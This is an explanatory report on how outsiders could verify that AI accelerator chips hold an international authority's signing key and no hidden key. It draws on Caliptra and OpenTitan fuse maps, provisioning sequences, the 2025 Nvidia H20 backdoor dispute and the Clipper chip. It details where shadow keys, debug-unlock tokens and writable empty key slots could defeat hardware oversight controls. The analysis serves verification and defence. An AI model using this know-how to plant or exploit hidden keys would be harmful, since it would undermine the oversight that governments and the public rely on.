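# Verifying that AI chips carry an international authority's root key and no hidden one

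## What is a root key, and why might an international body want its own in AI chips?

The largest AI models run on thousands of specialised processors, known as accelerators or AI chips. People who think about international agreements on AI often start with these chips, because few companies can design them and fewer can make them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls accelerators a natural place to anchor guarantees about AI development, both for that reason and because it takes so many of them. Some proposals would have each chip accept certain code or commands only if an international oversight body (the authority) has approved them with a cryptographic signature. That works only if every chip leaves the factory with the authority's public key inside it and with no shadow key, meaning any undisclosed key, secret or unlock code that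 gives its holder the same power.

No such authority exists, and no chipmaker has announced a chip with such a key. Evidence on how outsiders could check for the key comes from security hardware already on the market, laboratory work on chip inspection, and published designs.

### Signatures and hashes

A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered the file since. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to share freely.

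Because a file may be very large, signers sign a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

RSA, an old signature scheme still in wide use, can be illustrated with small numbers. The signer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3. The private key is the exponent 7, chosen because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Suppose the file's hash is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone with the public key can then compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and get a remainder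 of 4, which matches the hash. If someone has changed the file so that its hash is 5, the check still gives 4 and fails because the two numbers differ.

An attacker who sees 33 can find 3 and 11 at once, and from them the private exponent. Real RSA keys often use a product of 3,072 bits, about 925 decimal digits, which nobody knows how to split into its primes in any reasonable time. (Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.)

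*Governable AI* (2025), a proposal for enforcing rules on AI systems through a protected monitor, describes the same operations step by step. The signer plugs in a hardware token that holds the private key, a program computes the hash of the rules, and the token signs it. The rules and signature then go to the device, which recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The channel doesn't need to be secure, because this check detects any tampering.

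### How a chip decides what to run first

The first code a processor loads when it powers up can control everything that follows. The usual defence is secure boot, which *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a chain of signature checks. Code fixed in the chip (the boot ROM) checks a signature over the next piece of firmware, the low-level code that runs the device itself, and each stage then checks the one after it. The first check uses a public key called the root key. The maker puts this key in the boot ROM or in fuses, on-chip memory that can be written only once, so that nobody can swap it.

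Public keys are long and fuses take up space, so many chips store only a key hash. The full public key then arrives with the firmware, and the boot goes like this:

1. The boot ROM reads a package from outside the chip, containing the new code, a signature and a public key.
2. It hashes that public key and compares the result with the key hash in the fuses. If they differ, it stops.
3. It hashes the code and uses the public key to check the signature. If the check fails, it stops.
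4. If both checks pass, it runs the code, which repeats the procedure for the next stage.

An attacker who supplies a different public key will fail, because the key's hash will not match. An old version of the firmware might still work, since its signature stays valid forever. Petrie and Aarne therefore pair secure boot with rollback protection, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects older releases.

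Two open designs already work this way. In OpenTitan, a security chip, the boot ROM checks the first replaceable code against public keys belonging to the "Silicon Creator", and that code then authenticates the firmware of the chip's owner. Caliptra is a security block for data-centre processors, the small part of the chip that holds keys and checks signatures. Its boot ROM validates a signed list and checks the later firmware against it.

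A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the code, not that the code is good. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a review of the security hardware in vehicles, warns that a thief who obtains a manufacturer's private signing keys could send malicious but validly signed firmware to large numbers of cars.

### From drawing to data centre

Many parties handle an AI accelerator before it is put to use. Nvidia, for example, designs chips but owns no wafer factory. One of its chips is the H20, which it cut down to satisfy US export rules so that it could sell the chip in China. A designer's engineers describe the circuits, usually license some blocks from other firms, and produce a layout, which is a drawing of every layer of the chip. The layout normally includes the contents of the boot ROM.

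A mask shop, which may belong to the foundry, transfers each layer of the layout to a patterned plate called a mask. The foundry uses the masks to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, over months. The H20's foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, from which Nvidia ordered 300,000 chipsets in July 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025).

In the next step, wafer test, the foundry or a specialist test house touches fine probes to each die, the rectangle of silicon that will become one chip, and marks the ones that fail. A packaging house cuts up the wafer and mounts the good dies beside stacks of memory from a memory maker. The packaging house or another test house then runs the final test on the finished accelerator. A server manufacturer fits the accelerators to boards, builds the boards into servers and ships them to a data-centre operator.

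Producing one chip may involve half a dozen companies, often in several countries, and the first of them need not be the one that installs the key. Fuses get their values after the wafer is made, commonly during a test, when the chip is connected to equipment that can write to it.

### Two signatures instead of one

The chipmaker normally signs the firmware on today's accelerators. An agreement could require the chipmaker to write certain rules into that firmware, but the company could later sign a version without them, either by its own choice or under government pressure.

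Under the proposal, the chipmaker keeps its signing key, the authority gets its own, and the chip stores hashes of both public keys. The chip runs new security firmware only if both signatures are valid, so neither party can install it without the other's approval. If the chip accepted either signature alone, the chipmaker could still install firmware on its own, and the authority's key would only add a second way to get firmware accepted.

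The most detailed published version uses several states instead of a single authority. In the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, a small "guarantee processor" sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and can enforce rules on the chip's use. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that a set of "approvers" must all sign every change to those rules. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and their public keys would go into the processor when the device is assembled. Each update would expire, after three months in their example, and the device would lock if no valid update replaced it, so owners could not avoid a new rule by declining to install it.

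Expiry lets any one approver lock everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version. They also consider a voting scheme in which any *k* of *n* votes suffice, but this lets the others outvote any state with *n* − *k* votes or fewer. For example, if a rule needs four votes out of five and each state has one, four states can throttle a type of chip that mainly the fifth uses. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, which seems right.

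Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major states will not restrict their own AI work without credible assurance that rivals are doing the same, and that inspections thorough enough to provide it would expose secrets. They think a human inspectorate that every major power would trust is extremely difficult to create. A device that checks compliance with the rules on the spot and reports only the result might avoid both problems. The rules they have in mind include caps on the computing power used to train a model, limits on where a chip may operate, and expiring licences for very large computations.

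### Why a state would doubt it

Suppose a chipmaker announces that it has built such a chip. A suspicious government can buy one and check that it runs code with both signatures and rejects code with only one. A chip with a third, undisclosed key hash would pass both tests. Only code signed with the matching private key would reveal the hidden hash, and only the holder of that key can sign such code. Trying keys at random would not work in practice, because a 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

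Testing a chip from outside therefore cannot rule out a hidden key, and the alternative is to examine how the chip was designed and made. When the designer is not trusted, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides this task into verifying that the manufactured hardware matches its claimed design and verifying that the claimed design has no backdoors. The designer can also usually sign firmware updates, and could use them to change a chip after it has been inspected.

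Aarne and Petrie think that publishing a design openly would still leave some suspicion. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were public. They propose a review in which the designers justify each choice to foreign experts, but concede that some states may accept only a new, jointly developed design.

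### The H20 dispute

A dispute between China and Nvidia in the summer of 2025 shows what this kind of doubt can lead to when there is no agreed way to resolve it. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips during design and manufacture and trigger them later by remote signal. Ten days later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, a step that is not in itself a penalty under Chinese law. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. It told the company to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities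 and backdoors" and to submit supporting material.

The regulator did not name its experts. In *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, heise wrote that it knew of no confirmation that such technology was ready. The part about lawmakers was accurate, because the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, proposed location checks for advanced chips.

Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors, "nor do they provide any means for remote access or control by anyone". On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that nobody should build such controls. He called them a gift to hackers and pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in official access, where researchers soon found serious flaws. A week later Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips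 After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had been discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and security work.

The regulator's statement contained no technical evidence, and Nvidia's post gave outsiders no way to test its denial, so buyers had to choose whom to believe. Reber's objection also applies to the authority's key, because attackers can target a control built into every chip even if it is declared. Requiring two signatures weakens the objection, since a thief would need both private keys, but anyone who could stop the authority from signing could still hold up updates for every chip at once.

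### The position in December 2026

No government, treaty draft or chipmaker has publicly adopted an international root key for AI chips. The nearest thing to a diplomatic opening is the dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further meeting in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents.

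The talks that followed did not cover chip verification, at least in public. In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, and on the same trip Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed AI chips among the matters still in dispute.

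National controls have moved faster. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, Bloomberg) reported in December that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The act would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced processors and tell the US government if they suspect diversion. The American semiconductor industry's trade body had called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Nvidia has since said it will require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its location-tracking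 technology, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Standard).

Neither the bill nor Nvidia's policy involves an international body or a second signing key. Chipmakers could comply with the bill as drafted through facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chip itself. If they choose signals, chips sold abroad will carry a declared function of roughly the kind Beijing complained about in 2025, and foreign buyers will have more reason to ask whether the chips also have undeclared functions.

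## What must be shown to say a chip carries the authority's key and no hidden one?

Saying that a chip carries the authority's key and no hidden one involves four claims. A chip can satisfy one and still fail the next, so each needs its own evidence.

1. Presence: the chip stores a key hash in the place that the design sets aside for the authority.
2. Identity: the stored value is the hash of the authority's own public key and not of a lookalike.
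3. Enforcement: the chip uses that hash whenever it loads security firmware, and refuses firmware without a matching signature.
4. Exclusivity: no other key, secret or code gives anybody the same power.

### Reading a key and testing it

The presence of the authority's key is the easiest thing to show, because the evidence is a number that someone can read. Caliptra, the open security block mentioned in the previous section, is an example with public documents. Microsoft founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia, all of which design AI chips, and CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now maintains it. The group's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* defines a command that returns the contents of any fuse field not marked secret, and the key hashes are not marked secret. An inspector can use this command to read the 48 bytes in a key-hash field. The chip's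 own firmware returns those bytes, so the reading is only as trustworthy as that firmware.

Once the authority publishes its public key, anyone can check a chip's key by hashing the published key and comparing the result with the reading from the chip. The comparison has to cover all 384 bits, because an ordinary computer can make the roughly 4.3 billion attempts needed to find another key whose hash matches in the first eight characters, which may be all a hurried inspector reads. Storage order can also mislead an inspector. In the worked example in CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, a hash that begins b17ca877 is stored in the fuses as 77 a8 7c b1. A weak hash function can let a second key match the stored value, and the threat model in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the project's main specification, treats the old function SHA-1 as no protection.

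The value in a Caliptra fuse can also cover as many as 36 keys. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of the boot ROM, each firmware package contains two lists of public-key hashes, and the fuse holds a single hash over both. One list covers up to four keys for ECC, a conventional signature scheme. The other covers up to four or 32 keys, depending on the scheme, for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers.

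The boot ROM requires one valid signature from each list. If a chipmaker added one of its own keys to each list, it could sign without the authority, and the fuse would still hold the correct hash of lists that contained the authority's keys. So the authority would have to see both lists in full and compute the hash itself.

A chip can have the authority's key hash in its fuses and still fail to enforce it. In Caliptra, a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (here the control unit), reads a set of bits that mark which key-hash slots are valid. It copies the hash from one slot into a register, and the security block checks firmware against that register. If the control unit copied the wrong slot, the security block would not use the authority's hash. Caliptra's developers also publish a "fake" boot ROM for faster testing, which by default skips the firmware check. It works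 in a production chip only if someone sets a particular bit, but a chip built with it could have correct fuses and still run unchecked firmware.

Testers must show that the chip rejects firmware when the authority's signature is missing, altered or made with a revoked key. They have to test this both at a cold boot, when the chip starts from power-off, and during an update on a running chip, because Caliptra's boot ROM handles the two separately.

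Showing that a chip has no hidden key is harder than showing that it carries the authority's key. Each reading covers only one place in the chip, so no number of clean readings can prove that there is no hidden key elsewhere. Testing whether the chip refuses unauthorized code doesn't help either, since a chip with a hidden key hash would also pass. The practical approach is for the chipmaker to list every place that could hold a key or an unlock code and explain what each one does, and for outsiders to check that the list is complete.

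### What counts as a shadow key

Whether an undisclosed key or code is a shadow key depends on what its holder can do with it. In the two-signature scheme, the inspector should check whether the holder of each key or code in a chip could use it to run unapproved security firmware, directly or in several steps.

The simplest kind of shadow key is an extra signing key whose hash the chip accepts at boot alongside those of the declared keys. An unlock code instead lets its holder open a debug port, which engineers use to examine and control a chip from outside, and load code through it without a signature check.

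Some keys have no power over firmware but can authorise other keys. *Ownership Transfer* describes one in OpenTitan, the open security chip mentioned earlier. The chip's creator injects this key during manufacturing, and it can approve a new owner. The chip then writes the new owner's public keys into a slot. An undisclosed key of this kind would let its holder add a signing key years after any inspection.

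A chip can also carry a key that is inactive until the chip's lifecycle state changes. The lifecycle state is a one-way setting that records whether the chip is in testing, manufacturing, production or return for repair, and it determines which kinds of access are open. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes a key slot reserved for chips in the test and return states. The key in that slot can't approve firmware on a normal production chip, but it becomes active if someone moves the chip into the return state.

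One setting can also override another. Qualcomm's fuse table for its QCS5430 and QCS6490 processors lists a Qualcomm fuse that can override one the device maker controls. This override and the OpenTitan keys are disclosed, so none of them is a shadow key, but a chip maker could leave similar mechanisms out of its documents.

### A worked case: the Caliptra fuse map

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* includes a reference fuse map for version 2.1.1 of the Caliptra Subsystem, which combines the security block with the control unit and the circuits that manage fuses and lifecycle states. The map is guidance that chipmakers may extend, so it doesn't describe any particular product, but it shows how many things an inspector would have to account for in one ordinary, well-documented design.

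| Field in the map | What the holder of the matching key or code can do | What would account for it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 vendor key-hash slots | Sign firmware as the chipmaker | The key lists behind each filled slot, the holders of the private keys, and proof that nobody can fill the empty slots |
| 1 owner key-hash slot | Sign firmware as the chip's owner | The same, plus proof that the chip takes the owner's hash from this slot |
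| 8 production debug-unlock key hashes | Open debug access on a finished chip | The public keys, their holders, and what each of the eight levels opens |
| 10 lifecycle tokens | Move a chip to a later lifecycle state | Who generated and kept them, and which moves remain possible |
| 1 return-for-repair token | Reopen debug and test access on a production chip | Its holders, or a lifecycle state that rules out returns |
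| 1 manufacturing debug token | Open debug access before production | Proof that the chip has left the manufacturing state |
| 16 vendor-specific secret fields | Whatever the chipmaker designs | The purpose of each field and every circuit that reads it |

The vendor and owner slots come closest to the two-signature scheme, because Caliptra's boot ROM requires valid signatures from both parties. Putting the chipmaker's hash in one vendor slot and the authority's in another would not require both signatures, because the control unit selects only one vendor slot at a time. The chipmaker could sign without the authority whenever the chipmaker's slot was selected.

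The authority could take the owner's place, but Caliptra also has a command that installs an owner key hash. The chip records at boot whether the owner's hash came from the fuses, so it can evidently come from elsewhere. An agreement would need either a version of Caliptra without that option or a third mandatory signature, and either would require a design change.

The debug-unlock keys are the next most powerful. To use one, an engineer requests a level from one to eight, and the chip replies with its identifier and a random number. The engineer signs these with two private keys, and the boot ROM checks the public keys against the hash for that level, then checks the signatures. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) assigns the lowest level to the security block and the control unit, and lets the chipmaker decide what the others open. Debug access also lets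 an engineer write to the memory from which the control unit runs its code, without a firmware signature.

As a safeguard, the chip wipes its device secrets from working memory before it opens the port. An unlocked chip should therefore be unable to prove its identity to a remote party, and a verifier who asked for proof would notice. If nobody asked for proof, the chip would still run the engineer's code.

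The tokens are passwords, most of them 16 bytes long. A password is harder to account for than a public key, because anyone who has seen it can use it and nothing in the chip shows who has seen it. The return-for-repair token works only if someone also holds a particular pin active on the chip, and a chip that has entered the final production state can never move to the return state. A chipmaker that shipped only chips in that final state could leave the return token out of its inventory, but it would still have to list the eight debug-unlock keys, which work in that state.

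The vendor-specific secret fields are the least transparent part of the map. Each is 32 bytes long, the size of a SHA-256 hash. Together with 16 non-secret fields of the same size, they make up 1,024 of the roughly 3,430 bytes in the map, so the chipmaker can use about 30% of the listed space as it likes. Only circuits that the chipmaker adds can use the secret fields, and firmware can't read them back, so an inspector can't use the ordinary read command to confirm that a field is blank.

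Innocent uses for these fields are easy to find. CHIPS Alliance's example of how to define them contains four 48-byte keys. CHIPS Alliance also suggests that a chip could keep a secret in its fuses to authenticate requests to write other fuses, and that secret could then be used to install new keys.

### Why an empty slot matters

A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but not back. This protects a slot that already holds a hash, because changing the hash to a chosen new value would almost certainly require turning some 1s into 0s. An empty slot, however, can take any value. If the chipmaker leaves empty slots unlocked, a factory check can be accurate on the day and worthless a month later:

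1. An inspector reads the first vendor slot, finds the expected hash, and finds zeros in the other fifteen.
2. After delivery, someone with permission to write fuses puts a new hash in the second slot and marks that slot valid.
3. At a later cold boot the control unit selects the second slot, and the chip now trusts a key that the inspector never saw.

Caliptra's design allows this sequence. CHIPS Alliance says that the chipmaker writes the first vendor hash during manufacturing but can write the others in the field. Once the boot ROM has found a valid key, the chip locks that slot and all higher-numbered ones, but only until the next cold boot. This temporary lock protects a running chip against malicious software but does little against a party entitled to write fuses. CHIPS Alliance lets the chipmaker decide who may write them.

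The chipmaker can also lock a whole group of fuses permanently by writing a checksum of its contents. One group contains the other fifteen vendor slots, the bits that mark slots as valid, and the owner's hash, so locking it would lock all of them.

Empty slots have a legitimate use because they let a chipmaker change keys after a theft. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data-centre hardware specifications, requires secure-boot designs to permit key revocation or rotation. A chipmaker could keep this ability and still prevent anyone from adding undeclared keys later by filling the spare slots with declared reserve keys at the factory and then locking the group. The bits that revoke keys sit in a separate group, so the chipmaker could still retire a stolen key.

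In OpenTitan, for example, every byte of the root-key area is accounted for. Of its 464 bytes, four 68-byte keys take up 272, four 40-byte keys take up 160, and a hash over all eight slots takes up the remaining 32. The manufacturer locks the area before the chip leaves the factory, but the marks that label each slot as blank, provisioned or revoked stay writable, so a key written at the factory but marked blank might become active later. Inspectors would have to read the contents of each slot rather than rely on the marks.

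### Keys outside the fuses

A complete inventory of the fuses would still miss keys stored elsewhere. The boot ROM could contain a key hash as an ordinary constant, along with code that accepts any firmware matching it. A designer can also wire a constant directly into the logic, where it has no memory address, so no read command can reach it.

Caliptra itself has a password of this second type. It takes a blank chip to its first test state, and its hash is part of the circuit, identical in every chip of the design. The password has no power over a finished chip, because lifecycle states never run backwards, but it shows that wiring such values into logic is normal practice. (A hidden circuit could bypass the signature check without any key at all.)

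Signed firmware can introduce keys as well. Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, notes that the key for software updates may sit in a later boot stage or in the application itself. If the chipmaker and the authority both sign a firmware release that contains a third public key and accepts updates signed with it, the holder of the third key can then change the firmware alone, even though both signatures are valid and the fuses are correct. The authority would have to read every release before signing it, so this part of the inventory must be repeated each time.

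The inventory also has to cover what the chip accepts from outside, because a key need not be stored in the chip. For example, one of CHIPS Alliance's options for authorising fuse writes is a certificate that the control unit receives during boot.

Caliptra's open code doesn't settle these questions for a finished chip, because the project excludes foundry integration and post-manufacture testing from its scope, and its fuse controller is built on a proprietary fuse memory.

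### Which known risks apply

Richardson wrote his taxonomy as a working draft for the Internet Research Task Force, a research body linked to the group that sets internet standards. It is not itself a standard. He uses the term trust anchor for a public key that a device trusts from the start, and lists five risks to it. Three of them concern this subject directly:

- Replacement: someone swaps the anchor for one whose private key a different party controls. Here the chip would hold a lookalike, and the identity claim would be false.
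- Addition: someone adds further anchors beside the original. This is the shadow key, and exclusivity would fail.
- Removal: someone deletes the anchor or makes it unusable. In Caliptra the revocation bits stay writable so that the chip's owner can retire keys, and if the authority's key shared a list with others, the owner could revoke it and keep the rest.

The remaining two cases are theft and loss of a private key. Inspecting chips can't reveal either, because the chips are still exactly as declared. Theft still matters because a thief with the chipmaker's debug-unlock keys would have the same access as the chipmaker. The authority would have to guard its signing key as carefully as the chipmaker must guard those keys. Losing a key mainly makes it harder to keep chips running. If the authority lost its key, nobody could update the security firmware, and Richardson warns that a manufacturer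 in a similar position might have to recall or replace every device.

His list assumes that the manufacturer is honest, and he describes added anchors as ones the manufacturer has not authorised. Under an international agreement, the manufacturer and its government are both among the suspects. He considers replacing a fuse-based anchor improbable, which is reasonable for an outsider attacking a finished chip but has little bearing on a company that writes the fuses itself.

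### The statements to make and test

Richardson observes that disclosing the list of trust anchors usually causes no problem, while changing it does. A chipmaker could therefore publish most of the following, though not the passwords, without weakening its chips.

1. This is the complete fuse map for this model and version. Reviewers compare it with the design files and with the fuse memory in sample chips.
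2. These slots contain these values. Inspectors read all of them and compare every bit.
3. Each value is the hash of these key lists, and these parties hold the private keys. The authority recomputes the hashes. No test on the chip can confirm who holds a private key.
4. The chip checks the authority's signature at every cold boot and every update. Testers offer badly signed firmware, and reviewers read the code that selects the key.
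5. Nobody can write to any key slot after the chip leaves the factory. Testers try to do so on sample chips, which they then discard.
6. These are the debug-unlock keys, and this is what each level opens. Testers unlock sample chips at every level and record what they can reach.
7. This is how the factory generated the lifecycle tokens, these people have had access to them, and chips ship in this lifecycle state. Inspectors can read the state from the chip, but have to check the rest against factory records.
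8. Each vendor-specific field has this purpose, and these circuits read it. Reviewers trace those circuits through the design.
9. No constant in the boot ROM or the logic works as a key or password, apart from those listed. Reviewers search both.
10. This firmware release contains these keys and accepts these commands. The authority checks before it signs, and again for the next release.
11. The finished chip contains the circuits in the reviewed design and no others. Nobody can test this by operating the chip, and every statement that rests on the design files depends on it.

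## How does the key get into a chip, and when could witnesses watch?

Outsiders can check several of these statements only while the chip is in the factory. After it ships, no test can show who saw its unlock codes or whether a test machine kept a copy of its secrets. The best time to watch depends on which of two methods the chipmaker uses to put the key in the chip.

### Mask or fuses

The chipmaker can build the key hash into the circuit, for example as a constant in the boot ROM, so that the masks carry it onto every chip. Or it can leave fuses blank so that a test machine can write the hash into each chip at wafer test or final test.

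A key in the mask is the same in every chip of the design, as the authority's key should be. Witnesses can therefore check it at one event, when the chipmaker releases the layout to the foundry. They compare the constant in the layout with the authority's published hash. This check covers every chip made with those masks, but it doesn't rule out the foundry making a second set later. A shadow key in the mask would also be in every chip, so whoever planted it would risk discovery in any sample an inspector took apart.

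The drawback is that nobody can change a key in the mask. If a thief stole the authority's private key, existing chips would go on accepting it, and new chips would need at least one new mask and another production run of several months. The chipmaker could limit the damage by putting reserve keys in the boot ROM, with fuses that revoke them one at a time. A company that wanted to sell the same chip with and without the authority's key would need two versions of the mask. (A fuse that switched the check off would be cheaper, but it would defeat the purpose.)

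Fuses let the chipmaker choose the keys late in manufacturing and vary them by customer. A hidden key could therefore go only into chips bound for one country, and an inspector who checked a different batch would not find it. Fuses also shift trust to the test floor, where a machine that often belongs to neither the designer nor the buyer writes the values that determine whose firmware the chip will run.

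Real designs use both methods. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, each chip's own root secret goes into one-time memory, while the designer wires another secret value into the circuits before the layout goes to the foundry. OpenTitan's documents describe public keys for checking firmware that are stored in the boot ROM in one case and in fuses in another. Even if the authority's key were in the mask, witnesses would still need to watch the test floor, because a test machine could add a second key in the fuses.

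### From blank chip to finished chip in Caliptra

CHIPS Alliance publishes a sequence for provisioning the Caliptra Subsystem, but a chipmaker can use the Caliptra trademark without following that sequence. The sequence does not cover the security of the factory's own equipment and includes no role for witnesses, so any role for them must be inferred from what each step exposes.

A chip comes from the foundry in the raw state, in which almost nothing works. A test machine can reach only the lifecycle controller, the circuit that moves the chip from one state to the next. The sequence assumes every fuse is still blank, but nobody can read the fuses yet to check. At this stage a witness can do little more than count wafers and write down lot numbers.

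The test machine then unlocks the first test state by sending a password shared by every chip of this design. A witness can't find out how many people know it. The debug port now opens fully and the chip will run any code the machine loads, even if it is unsigned, so this is when a dishonest tester could do the most. A witness could ask for a reading of the fuses at this point, before anyone has a reason to write to them. The witness could also record and co-sign the hash of the test program, provided that somebody the authority trusts has read the program. Otherwise, the witness sees only what the program displays.

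Next the machine writes the lifecycle tokens and the token that opens debug access during manufacturing. These tokens are passwords, so a witness shouldn't see them. The witness can confirm that the fields are locked but not how many copies of the tokens exist. Some copies exist by design. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* describes similar tokens as "harvested by the silicon creator" soon after the machine writes them.

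Chips often travel between wafer test and final test. For this, Caliptra has eight unlocked and eight locked test states, whose numbers can only go up. If a chip left wafer test in locked state 0 and arrived at final test in locked state 1, somebody unlocked it on the way. Witnesses at both ends could record the number with almost no effort.

The authority's key hash goes in during the next state, manufacturing. The machine uses a token to enter this state, then writes the firmware key hashes, the hashes of the debug-unlock keys and a 64-byte seed for the chip's device secret. This is the most useful step for witnesses to attend. A witness can bring an independent copy of the published hash and compare it first with the file that the machine is about to write, then with a reading from the chip. The witness should also see the machine lock the fuses. The sequence requires the machine to lock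 the debug-unlock keys in this state, but the chipmaker decides whether to lock the spare firmware slots.

The device secret is rightly hidden from the witness, but someone else may have a copy. Richardson distinguishes secrets that a device generates for itself from secrets that factory equipment generates and loads. A secret generated on the chip never leaves it, but it is only as strong as the chip's random-number generator, and attackers have broken keys from weak generators before. Factory equipment that generates a secret can keep a copy. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by a cryptocurrency research company, rejects loading secrets from outside for this reason and adds that a compromised key need not leave any physical trace. A thief with a copied device secret could impersonate the chip, for instance with a program that identifies itself as a compliant accelerator,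 but could not use the secret to install firmware.

The chip then uses its secret to make a key pair and requests a device identity certificate. It attaches an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a shared secret can compute, to the request. A hardware security module verifies the checksum and signs the certificate. A witness could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips, since a surplus certificate might belong to a chip that exists only in software. The authority could add its own signature to each certificate. But neither the witness nor the module can tell whether a request came from a real chip or from a person who knows the shared secret.

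Finally the machine sends another token and the chip enters a production state, which shuts off debug access except to holders of the debug-unlock keys. A witness can read and record the new state, but should stay to watch the chipmaker write the vendor-specific fields. CHIPS Alliance's fuse table assigns those fields to the production state, so the chipmaker writes them after the last step of the published sequence.

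The chipmaker need not sign the certificate in the same factory. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues), written by engineers from Google and Microsoft, describes three arrangements. A company that builds chips for itself can run the whole process. A chipmaker that builds for one buyer can send the certificate requests to the buyer, who signs them when the chips arrive. For chips sold on the open market, as most AI accelerators probably would be, the chipmaker does everything and ships a finished part. Digital Content Protection (2025) describes a similar separation, in which one facility issues the certificates and the packaging and test house writes them into the chips. If the authority signed something on delivery, it could first inspect the chips outside the factory.

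### How OpenTitan does it

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* assumes that the foundry and the packaging house can't be trusted with secrets. The chip's creator therefore puts its own server on the test floor, with a hardware security module attached. Apart from the chip, this server is the only thing there that OpenTitan trusts with secrets. A cloud service authenticates the server before sending it the material it needs.

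Caliptra's test machine writes the device secret before the chip enters production, but an OpenTitan chip receives its secrets after it leaves the test states, when its boot ROM is already enforcing signatures. The chip runs the provisioning software only if the software's signature matches a public key in the boot ROM. If a designer changed the boot ROM to require the authority's signature as well, the chip would refuse any provisioning program that the authority hadn't approved. That would be a better safeguard than a witness watching a screen, although the earlier test states would still be open to the tester.

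Either the server or the chip can generate the device secrets. If the server generates them, it encrypts them for that particular chip, so the test house's machine can't read them as they pass through. If the chip generates them, the server only signs the certificate. The second method suits an international agreement better, because neither the creator nor the authority ever holds the secrets.

Two of OpenTitan's assumptions would cause problems under such an agreement. The way the chip and the server recognise each other depends on the foundry and the packaging house not colluding, but a government with both companies on its territory could order them to. OpenTitan also trusts the chip's creator, who controls the server and its keys, because it is designed to protect a chip company from its contractors. The authority would have to worry about the chip company as well.

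### Two agencies and the Clipper chip

Officials have attended chip programming before, when the US government's Clipper chip was made. The government kept a copy of each chip's secret key so that police with a warrant could decrypt calls. To make misuse harder, it split each copy between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. VLSI Technology manufactured the chips. A second company, Mykotronx, then wrote a serial number, the keys and some control software into memory that can be written only once, according to a 1993 description hosted by Idaho State University.

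Denning and Smid described the procedure in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Before each session, the agencies generated random numbers on their own computers and sealed them in numbered, tamper-evident packages. Officers from both agencies carried the packages to a secure room, loaded the numbers into a workstation and typed in more random characters. The workstation combined these inputs to produce the chip keys, then split each key into two shares, neither of which reveals anything about the key on its own. For example, if four bits of a key are 1011 and the first share is a random 0110, the second share is 1101, with a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ.

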